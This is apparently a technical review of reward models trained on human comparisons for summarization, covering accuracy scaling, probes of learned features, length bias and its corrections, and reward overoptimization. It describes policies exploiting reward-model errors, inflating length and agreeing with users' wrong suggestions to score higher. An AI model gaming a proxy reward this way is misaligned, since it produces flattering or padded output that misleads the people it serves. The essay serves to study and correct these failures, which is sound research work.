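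That choice may depend on the reader, and the readers of a summary are seldom the people who labeled it. *Information Satisfaction* (2026) compared generic summaries with ones written for a profile of the person judging them. The tailored version won 58.5% of 248 comparisons. In the first-round comparisons where the same model wrote both versions, the tailored one won 51 of 89, a margin that could easily be due to chance. Automatic metrics and AI judges, even those given the reader's profile, agreed with the readers at about the level of chance, so developers can't rely on either to replace asking the readers.

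## What the reward model picked up from the comparisons

The policy learns about human preference only through the reward model's scores, so its summaries depend on which features the reward model learned to score highly.

### How accuracy grew

Stiennon and colleagues trained seven reward models, with 160 million to 13 billion parameters, on 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons. They measured each model's accuracy as how often it gave the higher score to the summary a labeler preferred. Doubling the number of comparisons added about 1.1 percentage points of accuracy, and doubling the model's size added about 1.8. At that rate, going from 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons adds a little over 3 points, and another 3 would take about half a million comparisons. The 6.7B model trained on all the data predicted a labeler's choice almost as well as another labeler would.

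A reward model may predict labels more accurately than one human does, because learning from many labelers can average out their individual noise. Two labelers agreed on 70.8% of pairs from the 6.7B supervised baseline, so a model that always predicted the majority's choice would match between 70.8% and 82% of single labels. The lower figure applies if people are unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest, and the higher figure applies if they split in the same proportion on every pair. The 6.7B reward model matched 69.7%.

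Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found a similar trend on the same data with T5, another family of language models. Accuracy rose from 65.8% at 220 million parameters to 71.4% at 3 billion, or about 1.5 points per doubling of model size.

In later work at larger scale, size helped on some tests but not others. *WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) trained reward models of up to 72 billion parameters on about 15 million pairs of answers from StackExchange, using users' votes as the preferences. More data and larger models steadily improved the detection of deliberately flawed answers but did not clearly improve the prediction of subjective preferences. Wang and colleagues suspect that some of the subjective test labels reward style, while larger models become more neutral about it. Some of the gain OpenAI saw from larger reward models could have come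 from fitting its labelers' habits more closely, because the same group supplied both the training data and the test choices. Data quality can also matter more than model size. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a 1.7B reward model from a family trained on 26 million curated pairs beat the best earlier 70B model on average across seven benchmarks.

Accuracy also doesn't tell a developer how much better the policy's outputs can become. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a limit on that gain. They assume that the true quality of possible outputs follows a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. A set of $M$ comparisons involves at most $2M$ outputs, and the best of $n$ draws from a normal distribution lies at most about $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln n}$ above the mean. The gain in true quality, $\Delta$, therefore satisfies

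$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}},$$

where $K$ is the KL divergence the policy may use and $p$ is the share of outputs that are relevant to a given prompt. Doubling OpenAI's 64,832 comparisons would raise the limit set by the data by about 3% if $p$ were 1 and by about 7% if it were 0.001. In experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, a 70B reward model stood in for the human judges, and the predicted square root of a logarithm fitted the results closely.

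### Pairs with a known answer

A reward model's average accuracy doesn't show which features determine its scores. Stiennon and colleagues therefore constructed pairs of summaries in which one was meant to be better, and counted how often the reward models scored that one higher.

| Intended better summary | Intended worse summary | 1.3B | 6.7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original summary | Same summary with people's roles reversed | 93.1% | 97.4% |
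| Post's title | Title of another post from the same forum | 98.8% | 97.2% |
| Summary after a labeler improved it | Same summary before the edit | 81.2% | 83.7% |
| Post's first three sentences | Same sentences in shuffled order | 68.1% | 75.5% |
| Reference summary | Three random sentences from the post | 69.5% | 59.5% |
| Post's title | Title written twice | 84.6% | 58.4% |
| Reference summary of an embarrassing story | Same summary plus "What should I do?" | 34.3% | 74.5% |

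These figures come from the paper's appendix. In the main text, the 6.7B model's figures are slightly lower, at 97.2% for the reversed roles and 82.8% for the edits.

The role test covers a kind of error that word overlap misses. But the reward model's high score doesn't prove that it checks a summary against the post. A summary with its roles reversed may also be implausible by itself, and a language model could detect that without the post.

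Labelers who didn't know which version had been edited preferred the edited one 85.6% of the time (84.1% in the main text), close to the 6.7B model's 83.7%.

The reward model had learned roughly how often an edit helps, but it and the labelers mostly rejected different edits. They agreed on 76.7% of pairs, not counting those where the labeler was uncertain, and would have agreed on about 74% if each had rejected edits independently of the other. The model was also weaker on edits that made a summary shorter.

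The failures differ between the two models. The 1.3B model usually scored a single title above a repeated one, while the 6.7B model did so only 58% of the time. The 6.7B model also scored a proper summary above three random sentences less often than the smaller model. The 1.3B model failed the test with the added question. That test used r/tifu, a forum where people tell embarrassing stories and don't ask for advice, so the question misrepresents the post, but the model scored the version with the question higher 66% of the time. Greater size raised average accuracy but did not improve the model on every feature.

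### The reward model and simpler predictors

Stiennon and colleagues also tested how well ROUGE and other simple measures predicted labelers' choices. One measure, copying, ranks a summary higher if it takes more word pairs in order from the post, relative to the summary's length. Another, log probability, ranks a summary higher if the supervised baseline was more likely to write it. The same model wrote both summaries in every comparison, so a measure couldn't do well just by giving higher scores to the better model's style.

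| Agreement with a labeler's choice | 1.3B supervised baseline | 6.7B supervised baseline | 6.7B trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another labeler | 68.6% | 70.8% | 60.4% |
| 6.7B reward model | 70.8% | 69.7% | 62.3% |
| 1.3B reward model | 65.8% | 67.5% | 57.4% |
| Log probability (6.7B baseline) | 61.9% | 54.3% | 47.3% |
| Copying | 58.0% | 56.4% | 52.7% |
| ROUGE | 57.7% | 56.9% | 49.9% |

On the supervised baselines' summaries, the 6.7B reward model predicted people's choices about as well as another labeler did, and far better than any simple measure. On the smaller baseline's summaries, it agreed with the researchers 78.0% of the time, about the same as the labelers' 77.7%. ROUGE, the field's standard score, predicted people's choices no better than the amount of copying did.

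All the predictors did worse on the trained policy's summaries. ROUGE's accuracy fell from about 57% to 50%, which is chance, and the 6.7B reward model's fell from about 70% to 62%. Labelers also agreed less with each other on these closer choices, so the decline alone doesn't show that the reward model had become less reliable.

The 62% was measured under fairly favorable conditions. The KL penalty had kept the policy near the supervised baseline, and the reward model had already trained on similar outputs. About 8,700 of its 64,832 training comparisons were between two summaries from the same earlier policy, which had also been trained by reinforcement learning. A reward model trained only on the supervised baseline's summaries might have done worse.

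### Why accuracy doesn't make a safe target

A reward model that predicts most choices correctly can still be a bad thing to maximize, because many different reward functions fit the same comparisons. In the simplest case, the functions differ only in their zero point, which can even vary from post to post. As Eisenstein and colleagues point out, any reward $r(x,y)$ has the same loss as

$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) + C(x),$$

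where $C(x)$ can be a different number for every post $x$, because labelers only compare summaries of the same post. The constant doesn't affect the ideal policy either, since it multiplies the weight of every summary of that post by the same factor, $e^{C(x)/\beta}$. But it makes scores for different posts incomparable, and it causes trouble when a developer combines several reward models. The median of five scores means little if each model has its own constant for the post. Eisenstein and colleagues solved this by adding a small penalty to the training loss that pulls the sum of the two rewards in each pair toward zero.

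The harmful ambiguity is between features that occur together in the data. Let $k$ be the number of main points a summary includes, and let $q$ be 1 if it ends by asking for advice and 0 if it doesn't. Consider two reward functions, $r_A = k$ and $r_B = q$. Each gap below is the first summary's reward minus the second's.

| Pair | First summary | Second summary | Gap under $r_A$ | Gap under $r_B$ |
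|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training 1 | $k=2,\ q=1$ | $k=1,\ q=0$ | 1 | 1 |
| Training 2 | $k=3,\ q=1$ | $k=2,\ q=0$ | 1 | 1 |
| Training 3 | $k=4,\ q=1$ | $k=3,\ q=0$ | 1 | 1 |
| New | $k=3,\ q=0$ | $k=1,\ q=1$ | 2 | −1 |

Labelers preferred the first summary in every training pair. $r_A$ and $r_B$ both rank these pairs correctly with identical score gaps, so their losses are equal, and a million more such pairs wouldn't separate them. On the new pair, $r_A$ predicts that 88% of people will prefer the fuller summary, while $r_B$ predicts that 73% will prefer the thin one with the question. If training happens to produce $r_B$, the policy will learn to end with a question and won't be rewarded for covering the story.

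The r/tifu test may be a real example. Most posts in the TL;DR dataset concern relationships, and the posters often want advice, so a good summary usually includes a closing question. On such posts, a reward for conveying the writer's purpose and a reward for the question itself would give similar scores. On r/tifu, the two rewards would favor different summaries, and OpenAI's two reward models gave opposite results.

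Eisenstein and colleagues demonstrated the problem on TL;DR with reward models that differed only in their random seeds. At each of three sizes, they pretrained five T5 models from different seeds and trained five reward models from each, again with different seeds. The 25 reward models at each size had almost the same accuracy, with a standard deviation below one percentage point. But when each model picked the best of 16 summaries of a post, two models with different pretraining seeds picked different summaries more than half the time.

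Some of those differences are harmless, because several of the 16 summaries may be equally good. The scores are stronger evidence, because each reward model gave its top-ranked summaries much higher scores than the other models did, especially models with a different pretraining seed. Using larger models didn't close the gap. Part of each model's high scores for those summaries therefore came from its own starting point, not from the human comparisons.

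Optimization makes such errors more important than their frequency suggests. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective*, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain that accuracy measures the average error on the outputs people compared, but the errors that matter are those on the outputs the policy ends up choosing. Suppose a reward model ranks summaries perfectly, except that one in every 1,000 summaries from the supervised baseline is a bad one that it gives the highest score. At most 0.2% of random pairs would expose the mistake. But a system that wrote 1,000 summaries of a post and kept the highest-scoring one would return a bad summary 63% of the time.

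That selection corresponds to a KL divergence of 5.9 from the baseline, compared with 14 for OpenAI's larger policy, although reinforcement learning has to diverge further than selection to reach the same reward. Besides picking out rare errors, a trained policy can learn to write summaries that the baseline almost never produced, so labelers had little chance to judge them.

A reward model can even rank every pair correctly and still be poor for training. Accuracy depends only on which summary scores higher, while training also depends on how far apart the scores are. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that training is slow when rewards vary little across a policy's likely outputs. The time needed for a given improvement has a lower bound proportional to the variance of the rewards to the power of −1/3, so cutting the variance to an eighth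 doubles the bound. In the paper's experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters, a less accurate reward model sometimes led to better results than the true reward because its scores varied more across outputs. The variance also depends on the policy, so a reward model that works well for one policy can be nearly useless for another.

### When the labels miss what matters

So far, the argument has assumed that labelers respond fully to the differences between two summaries. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, drops that assumption. If $\Delta^*$ is the reward gap that a labeler would see after careful thought, Xing models the log odds of the actual choice as

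$$\ell = \eta + \beta\Delta^*.$$

Here $\beta$ is the labeler's attention to the difference (not the KL coefficient), and $\eta$ is a default tendency, such as a taste for a familiar format. Suppose one summary is better by 2.0 because the other contains a subtle error. With full attention ($\beta = 1$), 88% of labelers would choose the better one. With $\beta = 0.1$, only 55% would, and the reward model would learn to score the two summaries almost equally, even with more labels from equally hurried people.

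A consistent preference for a format is even harder to detect. If each summary's format adds a fixed amount to its appeal, the choices fit the reward model's formula perfectly, and the learned reward includes that amount. The comparisons contain no evidence that this is a mistake.

Uneven attention can also produce a wrong ranking even when most people choose the better summary in every pair. Suppose A is the best of three summaries, B is second and C is the worst. A's advantage is hard to notice, so only 52% of people choose A over B and 52% choose A over C. C's weakness next to B is obvious, so 73% choose B over C. If people compare each pair equally often, the best-fitting rewards rank the summaries by the sum of their win rates. B gets 0.48 + 0.73 = 1.21 and A gets 0.52 + 0.52 = 1.04, so the reward model puts B first.

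Xing found more inconsistencies of this kind than chance would produce in human votes on pairs of chatbots. The TL;DR comparisons might contain fewer, because OpenAI paid its labelers by the hour and trained them to read the post, but Xing did not test those comparisons.

### Probes of newer reward models

Reward models trained on far more data still make the same kinds of error. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five such models. Three were from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family, including the leader on RewardBench 2, a standard accuracy test. They used questions with known answers so that they could change the form of a response without changing its correctness.

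All five reward models penalized expressions of doubt. When a correct answer began with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is", the models' accuracy in choosing it over a wrong one fell by an average of 22.6%. An answer's position in a list also affected its score. When a user suggested a wrong answer to a question the models could otherwise get right, the models favored agreeing with the user 24% to 63% of the time. Length still affected the scores, though in several newer models the bias had turned against long answers.

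Fein and colleagues could remove some of these biases with a simple correction. For the penalty on doubt, they averaged a reward model's internal activations over hedged answers and over direct ones, and took the difference as a direction $\mathbf{p}$ of length 1. They then removed the part of each activation $\mathbf{h}$ that lies along it:

$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} - (\mathbf{p}^{\top}\mathbf{h})\,\mathbf{p}.$$

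After this correction, the models penalized doubt much less, but their average accuracy on RewardBench 2 was still 70.1%. The benchmark score therefore couldn't show whether a reward model had the bias.

The correction also reduced the effects of length and position, but it didn't work for agreement with users. Removing the direction for agreement either made the models less willing to agree with correct suggestions as well as wrong ones, or caused other losses. In these models, the signal for agreement overlaps with signals for a good answer, much as the question and the writer's purpose overlap in the TL;DR data.

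Developers also can't reliably find such features by breaking a score down into its parts. *reward-lens* (2026) calculated how much each component of two widely used reward models contributed to the score, then intervened on the components to measure their actual effects. The rankings by calculated contribution and by measured effect had average correlations of −0.26 in one model and −0.03 in the other. To learn what a score depends on, a developer has to change the text, as OpenAI's labelers did with their edits, or change the model's internals, and see whether the score changes.

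## Why longer summaries win

A reward model can easily learn to use length, and doing so would help it a little in predicting OpenAI's comparisons, because labelers chose the longer summary slightly more often than the shorter one. It is hard to say how much of that preference was a mistake, since a longer summary usually includes more of the post's content.

### What the extra words are worth

Stiennon and colleagues had labelers rate summaries from 1 to 7 on coverage, accuracy, coherence and overall quality. The policies trained on feedback beat the supervised baselines on all four, most clearly on coverage, and models that scored higher on coverage also tended to score higher overall. The labelers' instructions also favored coverage over brevity, listing essence first and concision fifth.

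Labelers also usually added words when they edited summaries to improve them. The averages in the paper imply that about three in four of these edits made the summary longer.

*Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) divides the quality of an answer into two parts. Desirability covers properties such as trustworthiness, which don't depend on length. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer, which grows with length. A labeler who prefers a longer summary because it contains more information is doing the job properly. But *DecipherPref* (2023) points out that a long summary can also seem more credible because it looks comprehensive, and cites earlier research suggesting that human evaluators may be biased toward length.

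The feedback model summarized the beach-date post in 28 words, and the supervised baseline used 25. The feedback model's summary includes the detail that the writer is nervous and excited, but also a "Thanks!" that adds no information.

In any one comparison the effect of length was small. When the 6.7B supervised baseline wrote both summaries, labelers chose the longer one 56.9% of the time, and the 6.7B reward model gave it the higher score 60.3% of the time. On the 1.3B baseline's summaries the two rates were the same, at about 54%. The labelers' edits give clearer evidence that the reward model favored length more than people did:

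| Improving edit | 6.7B reward model favors the edit | Labelers favor the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Made the summary longer | 89.2% | 88.6% |
| Made the summary shorter | 66.0% | 76.2% |

These figures come from the paper's appendix. For the shortening edits, the main text gives 62.6% for the reward model and 76.4% for people. In both sets of figures, the reward model matched people when an improvement added words and fell 10 to 14 points behind them when it removed words. The labelers also favored shortening edits less often than lengthening ones. They may have been biased toward length, or a 40-token summary may be harder to improve by cutting. The 1.3B reward model favored 63.6% of the shortening edits, so the larger model was hardly better.

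### A window of 24 to 48 tokens

The researchers expected length to cause problems, so they restricted it. They kept only reference summaries of 24 to 48 tokens and defined the task as writing the best possible summary in fewer than 48. Trained policies tended to write close to the upper limit, so the filter also ensured that there were enough references of similar length for comparison. The researchers had also noticed that summaries under 16 tokens were usually poor. The reward model later scored the discarded references more than 0.5 lower on average, which corresponds to odds of about 1.6 to 1 against them. Because the model favors length, however, its scores are not a neutral measure of the quality of short summaries.

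Inside this window, no summary could be more than twice as long as another. That left little room for a preference for length to affect the summaries, and the experiment could not show how long a policy would make them without the limit.

In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) later applied direct preference optimization (DPO) to the same TL;DR comparisons. DPO trains the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. The preferred summaries averaged 37.9 tokens and the rejected ones 35.2, a difference of 8%. A 2.8-billion-parameter model trained on them without length control wrote summaries about twice as long on average, far outside the range of lengths that labelers had compared. Weaker penalties for departing from the starting model led to longer summaries.

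The doubling shows that an 8% difference in the labels can lead to a 100% difference in the output. It is not an estimate of what OpenAI's policy would have done, because DPO is a different algorithm and the model was smaller.

### The correction for length

Stiennon and colleagues estimated the effect of length with a logistic regression, a model that predicts the probability of one of two outcomes. It predicted which summary a labeler preferred from the identity of the two policies and the logarithm of the ratio of the summaries' lengths. Such a model has the form

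$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\!\left(a_A - a_B + k\,\ln\frac{\ell_A}{\ell_B}\right).$$

Here $a_A$ and $a_B$ are the strengths of the policies that wrote summaries $A$ and $B$, $\ell_A$ and $\ell_B$ are their lengths, and $k$ measures how strongly length affects the choice. After fitting the model, the researchers set the log ratio to zero, as if both summaries had the same length, and calculated the remaining preference.

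An illustration with invented numbers shows the size of the adjustment. Suppose labelers prefer a policy's summaries to the references 70% of the time, the policy's summaries have 40 tokens, the references have 32, and $k$ is 1. Then

$$\ln\frac{0.70}{0.30} - 1\times\ln\frac{40}{32} \approx 0.847 - 0.223 = 0.624,$$

and $\sigma(0.624)$ is about 0.65. At equal length, labelers would prefer the policy's summaries 65% of the time.

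Controlling for length reduced the preference for the 6.7B policy over the reference summaries by about 5 percentage points, to around 65%. Differences in length explained about a third of the gap between the policy and the supervised baseline of the same size, so most of the gain from feedback came from something else. When the researchers plotted preference against length, the policy was ahead of the baseline at every length.

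The paper does not report $k$, and a 5-point drop fits very different values. In the illustration, the same drop could come from a weak effect and a large difference in length or from a strong effect and a small difference:

| Policy's summaries are longer by | Value of $k$ that lowers 70% to 65% | Implied preference for a summary twice as long, from an equally strong policy |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.3 | 84% |
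| 25% | 1.0 | 67% |
| 45% | 0.6 | 60% |

All three rows give the same corrected result inside the window, but their results would differ greatly if a policy could write longer summaries.

### The same adjustment on news

Labelers rated summaries of the CNN/DM news articles instead of choosing between them. The researchers therefore used linear regression to estimate, for each source of summaries, how much the overall rating rose with every 100 additional characters.

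| Source of the summary | Average characters | Overall rating (1–7) | Rise per 100 characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| First three sentences of the article | 475 | 6.23 | 0.34 |
| Reference summaries | 314 | 5.54 | 0.14 |
| T5 trained on news summaries | 316 | 5.92 | 0.30 |
| 6.7B supervised baseline (TL;DR) | 127 | 4.41 | 0.38 |
| 6.7B feedback policy (TL;DR) | 175 | 5.25 | 0.87 |

The first three sentences of an article were rated 0.69 points higher than the reference summaries, but they were also about 50% longer. Their ratings rose by 0.34 points per 100 characters, so at the references' length of 314 characters they would score 5.68, still slightly above the references' 5.54. On this calculation, length accounts for about four fifths of the gap.

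At the references' own rate of 0.14 points per 100 characters, however, lengthening them to 475 characters adds only 0.23 points, or a third of the gap. The choice of rate also matters when comparing the feedback policy with the supervised baseline. The policy's news summaries were 48 characters longer and scored 0.84 points higher. Length accounts for about a fifth of that difference at the baseline's rate and half at the policy's.

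The TL;DR regression used a single length coefficient for every policy, so it could not show whether extra length helps some policies more than others. The news ratings suggest that one coefficient is too simple. The rates in the table differ by a factor of more than three, even when length is measured proportionally instead of in characters. An extra phrase helps a summary more when it tells the reader something.

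Adjusting for length would help the feedback policy on news. It had learned to write summaries of the length typical on Reddit, and its news summaries were little more than half as long as those of the models trained on news. Stiennon and colleagues expected it to score higher if it wrote more. That is plausible, but a 300-character summary would be more than four standard deviations longer than the policy's average, so the regression provides little evidence of how good it would be.

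### Tasks where length was most of the gain

Length can account for far more when it isn't confined to such a narrow range. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) tested question answering and dialogue, not summaries, with 7-billion-parameter models that are now several generations old. It used three datasets: human judgments of long answers to general questions (WebGPT), technical answers ranked by votes on StackExchange (Stack), and dialogues with synthetic preferences (RLCD).

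They asked how much of the rise in reward would remain if outputs had not become longer. To find out, they sorted the outputs from before and after reinforcement learning into buckets 20 tokens wide and compared rewards only within each bucket. The average of these differences is the non-length reward gain:

$$\text{NRG} = \sum_b w_b\left(\bar r^{\,\text{after}}_b - \bar r^{\,\text{before}}_b\right).$$

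Here $\bar r_b$ is the average reward in bucket $b$, and $w_b$ is the share of all outputs, before and after training, that fall into it.

Suppose there are only two buckets. Before training, 80 outputs are short with a reward of 0, and 20 are long with a reward of 1. After training, 20 are short with a reward of 0.1, and 80 are long with a reward of 1.1. The average reward has risen from 0.2 to 0.9, but within each bucket it has risen by only 0.1. The non-length share of the gain is therefore 0.1 out of 0.7, or 14%.

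| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average tokens before and after | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Total reward gain | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Non-length reward gain | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| Non-length share | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate over the starting model, learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate over the starting model, length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

The 2% is the least certain of these shares because the WebGPT outputs before and after training hardly overlapped in length, so few buckets allowed a comparison. With a stronger KL penalty, which kept the lengths closer together, the share was 15%.

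The Stack result is the most relevant to the TL;DR experiments. Singhal and colleagues attribute its higher share of gains not due to length partly to a length limit, since the starting model's answers were already close to the maximum and the policy could not gain much by writing more. OpenAI's 48-token limit would have had the same effect, so the finding that length explained only a third of the gap depends partly on that limit.

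The last row of the table comes from a policy whose reward ignored content entirely. If $\ell$ is the length of an output and $L$ is a target length, such as 156 tokens for WebGPT, the reward was

$$R^* = 1 - \left|\frac{\ell}{L} - 1\right|.$$

The policy rewarded only for length did about as well as the ordinary policy, which was trained on human or synthetic preferences. The judges were language models simulating human annotators, and they may favor length themselves, but they were responding to more than length. On WebGPT, the length-only policy's answers averaged 118 tokens, about half as long as the ordinary policy's. Picking the longest of eight samples from the starting model gave 141 tokens and won only 48% of the time. Training for length without the KL penalty also did worse on WebGPT and RLCD. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty ruled out repetition and filler, so the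 policy had to add description instead. If so, even a reward for length alone can add some real information.

On WebGPT, the reward model was also less accurate than OpenAI's. It was right 61.5% of the time, while the reward models for Stack and RLCD reached 70% and 80%. Balancing the WebGPT training data so that longer answers no longer won more often lowered accuracy to 52.6%, barely above chance. OpenAI's reward model matched about 70% of labelers' choices on the 6.7B baseline's summaries. Always choosing the longer summary would have matched 57%, so the model had learned more than length.

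### Remedies

The simplest remedy is to change what labelers judge. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), a follow-up at OpenAI, asked labelers to treat each summary's length as its budget. When comparing a 100-token summary with a 200-token one, they chose whichever used its own budget better. Length then had no significant effect on judged quality, and the researchers didn't need to correct for it afterwards. This method relies on labelers being able to imagine the budget, and it removes the reward for extra length even where that length would help the reader.

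Most other remedies change the training. A developer can subtract a penalty from the reward for each token, but Singhal and colleagues found this unreliable. Their penalty worked only on the dialogue data. Even there, the outputs were still longer than the starting model's, and they lost 56% of comparisons with outputs from the policy trained without the penalty. On the other two datasets, the reward did not rise.

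Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, explain why subtraction can go wrong. A penalty that is simply added to the reward can be earned back by brevity alone. Take a good summary of 48 tokens with a reward of 0.8 and a useless fragment of 5 tokens with a reward of 0.1. With a penalty of 0.02 per token, the good summary ends up with −0.16 and the fragment with 0, so training favors the fragment. Li and colleagues multiply instead:

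$$\hat R = R\cdot\frac{1}{1+\alpha\,\ell/\bar\ell},$$

where $\bar\ell$ is the average length of the policy's current answers to the same prompt and $\alpha$ sets the strength. With $\alpha = 1$ and only these two summaries in the group, the good one keeps 0.28 and the fragment 0.08. In their tests on chat and reasoning tasks, this shortened answers while the task reward rose about as much as in ordinary training.

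Multiplication works only if rewards are never negative, and the analysis of this method assumes they range from 0 to 1. OpenAI set the average reference summary's reward to zero, so summaries could have negative rewards. Multiplication would penalize a summary with a reward of −1 less if it were longer, so anyone using this method on such a reward would first have to rescale it.

A third approach gives length a term of its own during training, so that the model does not have to explain length's share of the preference in some other way. Park and colleagues did this for DPO. If $y_w$ is the preferred summary, $y_l$ the rejected one and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the starting model, their loss for one comparison is

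$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}+\alpha\big(|y_w|-|y_l|\big)\right).$$

With $\alpha$ at 0.05, being 10 tokens longer adds 0.5 to the preferred summary's log-odds of winning, so length alone predicts a 62% chance that it wins. The policy learns less from that comparison and more from one where the shorter summary won. This resembles OpenAI's regression, but it changes what the policy learns, not just how researchers score it afterwards.

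On TL;DR, the added length term shortened outputs considerably and lowered the win rate slightly, though the drop was not statistically significant. When Park and colleagues compared models with the same average output length, those trained with the term won close to 15% more often. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) reports better overall results than ordinary DPO, with answers 10–40% shorter.

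Park and colleagues' test used GPT-4 as the judge, with a prompt resembling one that many DPO papers use. *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* (2024), which proposes another remedy, prints the TL;DR version of that prompt. This version asks for the most important points without irrelevant details and describes a good summary as "both precise and concise". OpenAI's instructions to its labelers gave concision far less weight, so the two sets of win rates measure slightly different things.

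Correcting a reward model's preference for length can also go too far. Fein and colleagues tested reward models on math questions with three answers each: a correct one of about 170 words, a wrong one of similar length, and the same correct one padded to about 480 words. An older model picked out the correct answer far more often when it was padded. Several of the newest models, whose developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, more often scored the wrong answer above the correct one when the correct one was padded. Removing the direction for length from the models' activations narrowed the gap in both cases.

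### What a length penalty can move instead

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, found that a penalty can succeed on length and do harm elsewhere. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on general instructions against a current reward model and subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens, with four runs at each setting. As the penalty rose to its highest setting, the results changed as follows:

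| | No penalty | Highest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average answer length (tokens) | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open trivia questions (TriviaQA) | 0.56 | 0.41 |

Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, did not change, so a developer who checked only length and MMLU would have called the length penalty a success. But confidence and trivia accuracy changed only when training included the penalty, which shows that the penalty caused the change. Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution, meaning that training pressure moves from the penalized feature to another one that the reward model also favors. Hedging takes words, and reward models tend to score confident answers higher, so the length penalty and the reward model both discourage hedging.

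A simplified version of their mathematics shows what decides the outcome. Suppose the learned reward is the sum of length, confidence and true quality, each scaled to a standard deviation of 1 and normally distributed among the starting model's answers. Removing length from the reward then changes the ideal policy's average confidence and quality by

$$\Delta_{\text{confidence}} = -\frac{\rho_{LC}}{\beta},\qquad \Delta_{\text{quality}} = -\frac{\rho_{LQ}}{\beta},$$

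where $\rho_{LC}$ and $\rho_{LQ}$ are the correlations of length with confidence and with quality, and $\beta$ is the KL coefficient. If longer answers are usually less confident, removing length raises confidence. If longer answers are usually better, it lowers quality. Both correlations belong to the starting model's own answers. A benchmark with a fixed set of answers has different correlations, and it gives the reward model the same score whether the correction will help or hurt.

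One published correction for length bias had different effects across prompts and within a single prompt. Across all 805 prompts in AlpacaEval, it cut the average correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037. But a policy's answers are judged against other answers to the same prompt, and in that comparison all four of the newest reward models penalized length after the correction. For three of them, the correlation was stronger than before.

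Evaluators can also control for length when they compare finished policies, much as OpenAI did in 2020. Length-controlled AlpacaEval does this and has been a useful check on models that win by writing more. It examines a policy's own outputs, but Lamparth and colleagues point out that it doesn't show whether confidence or flattery has changed along with length. They surveyed 30 published works on correcting reward biases and found none with enough evidence to show that it had removed a bias without moving it elsewhere or overcorrecting.

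Their experiment did not involve summaries. Coverage is probably the feature of a summary most closely tied to length, so the first thing to check after adding a length penalty would be which facts had disappeared.

### Whether the 2020 correction is enough

A regression can separate the effects of length and quality only if the longer text is not always the better one. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had practicing lawyers compare AI-written legal documents that were deliberately written to differ in quality. The better document was also the longer one in 99.3% of pairs, so no statistical adjustment could have separated the two effects. The researchers instead regenerated the weaker documents to be longer than the better ones and asked 12 of the lawyers to judge 300 such pairs. The lawyers' preference for the better document fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

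If the reversal changed only the contribution of length, then length accounted for about two thirds of the original advantage over chance. Yang and colleagues caution that this does not measure bias, because the longer versions may have contained more useful analysis. In the original pairs, the lawyers were no more likely to choose the better document when the difference in length was large. They may have responded to which document was longer and not to how much longer, whereas OpenAI's regression assumes a steady effect of the length ratio. Legal documents that differ by hundreds of words are very different from 40-token summaries, so the two-thirds estimate is weak evidence about TL;DR.

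OpenAI's data were better suited to a regression because the researchers had made sure that the lengths overlapped. The correction supports the claim that people preferred the policy's summaries to references of similar length, between 24 and 48 tokens. The policy also beat the supervised baseline across that range, so length bias is not a good explanation for the main result.

But the 65% may understate how much better the policy's summaries were for a reader with room for 48 tokens, because setting the length ratio to zero removes credit for the additional information in a longer summary along with any bias toward length. The correction also adjusted only the evaluation, after the policy had already learned from a reward model that undervalued edits making a summary shorter and better.

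A stronger test would have each model summarize the same posts at several fixed lengths, some well above 48 tokens. Comparing summaries of equal length would show which model writes better ones. Labelers could also compare a short summary with a padded version of it, which would show how much they favor length alone.

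## What happens when the reward is optimized too hard

Length is only one of the features that a policy can exploit when the reward model overvalues it. Stiennon and colleagues also tested how far they could optimize a policy against a reward model before its summaries got worse, whatever error in the reward model caused the decline. They trained policies against one reward model with KL penalties of different strengths, and asked labelers to compare each policy's summaries with the reference summaries.

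### The rise and the fall

This experiment used an earlier reward model with 1.3 billion parameters, trained on 47,145 of the 64,832 comparisons that the researchers eventually collected. The most heavily optimized summaries in its training data came from a system with a KL divergence of only 3.2 from its supervised baseline. Policies trained against this reward model diverged further. Lowering the KL coefficient from 0.10 to 0.07 to 0.05 raised the divergence from 3.8 to 9.4 to 19.0. The most extreme policy reached 250. Over a 48-token summary, that makes each token typically about 180 times as likely under the policy as under the baseline.

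The reference summaries have an average reward of 0, so a policy's reward predicts how often labelers will prefer its summaries to the references. A reward of 3, for example, predicts 95%. Under light optimization, labelers did prefer the policy's summaries more often. As optimization continued, labelers preferred the summaries less often than the reward predicted, and eventually their preference declined even as the reward kept rising.

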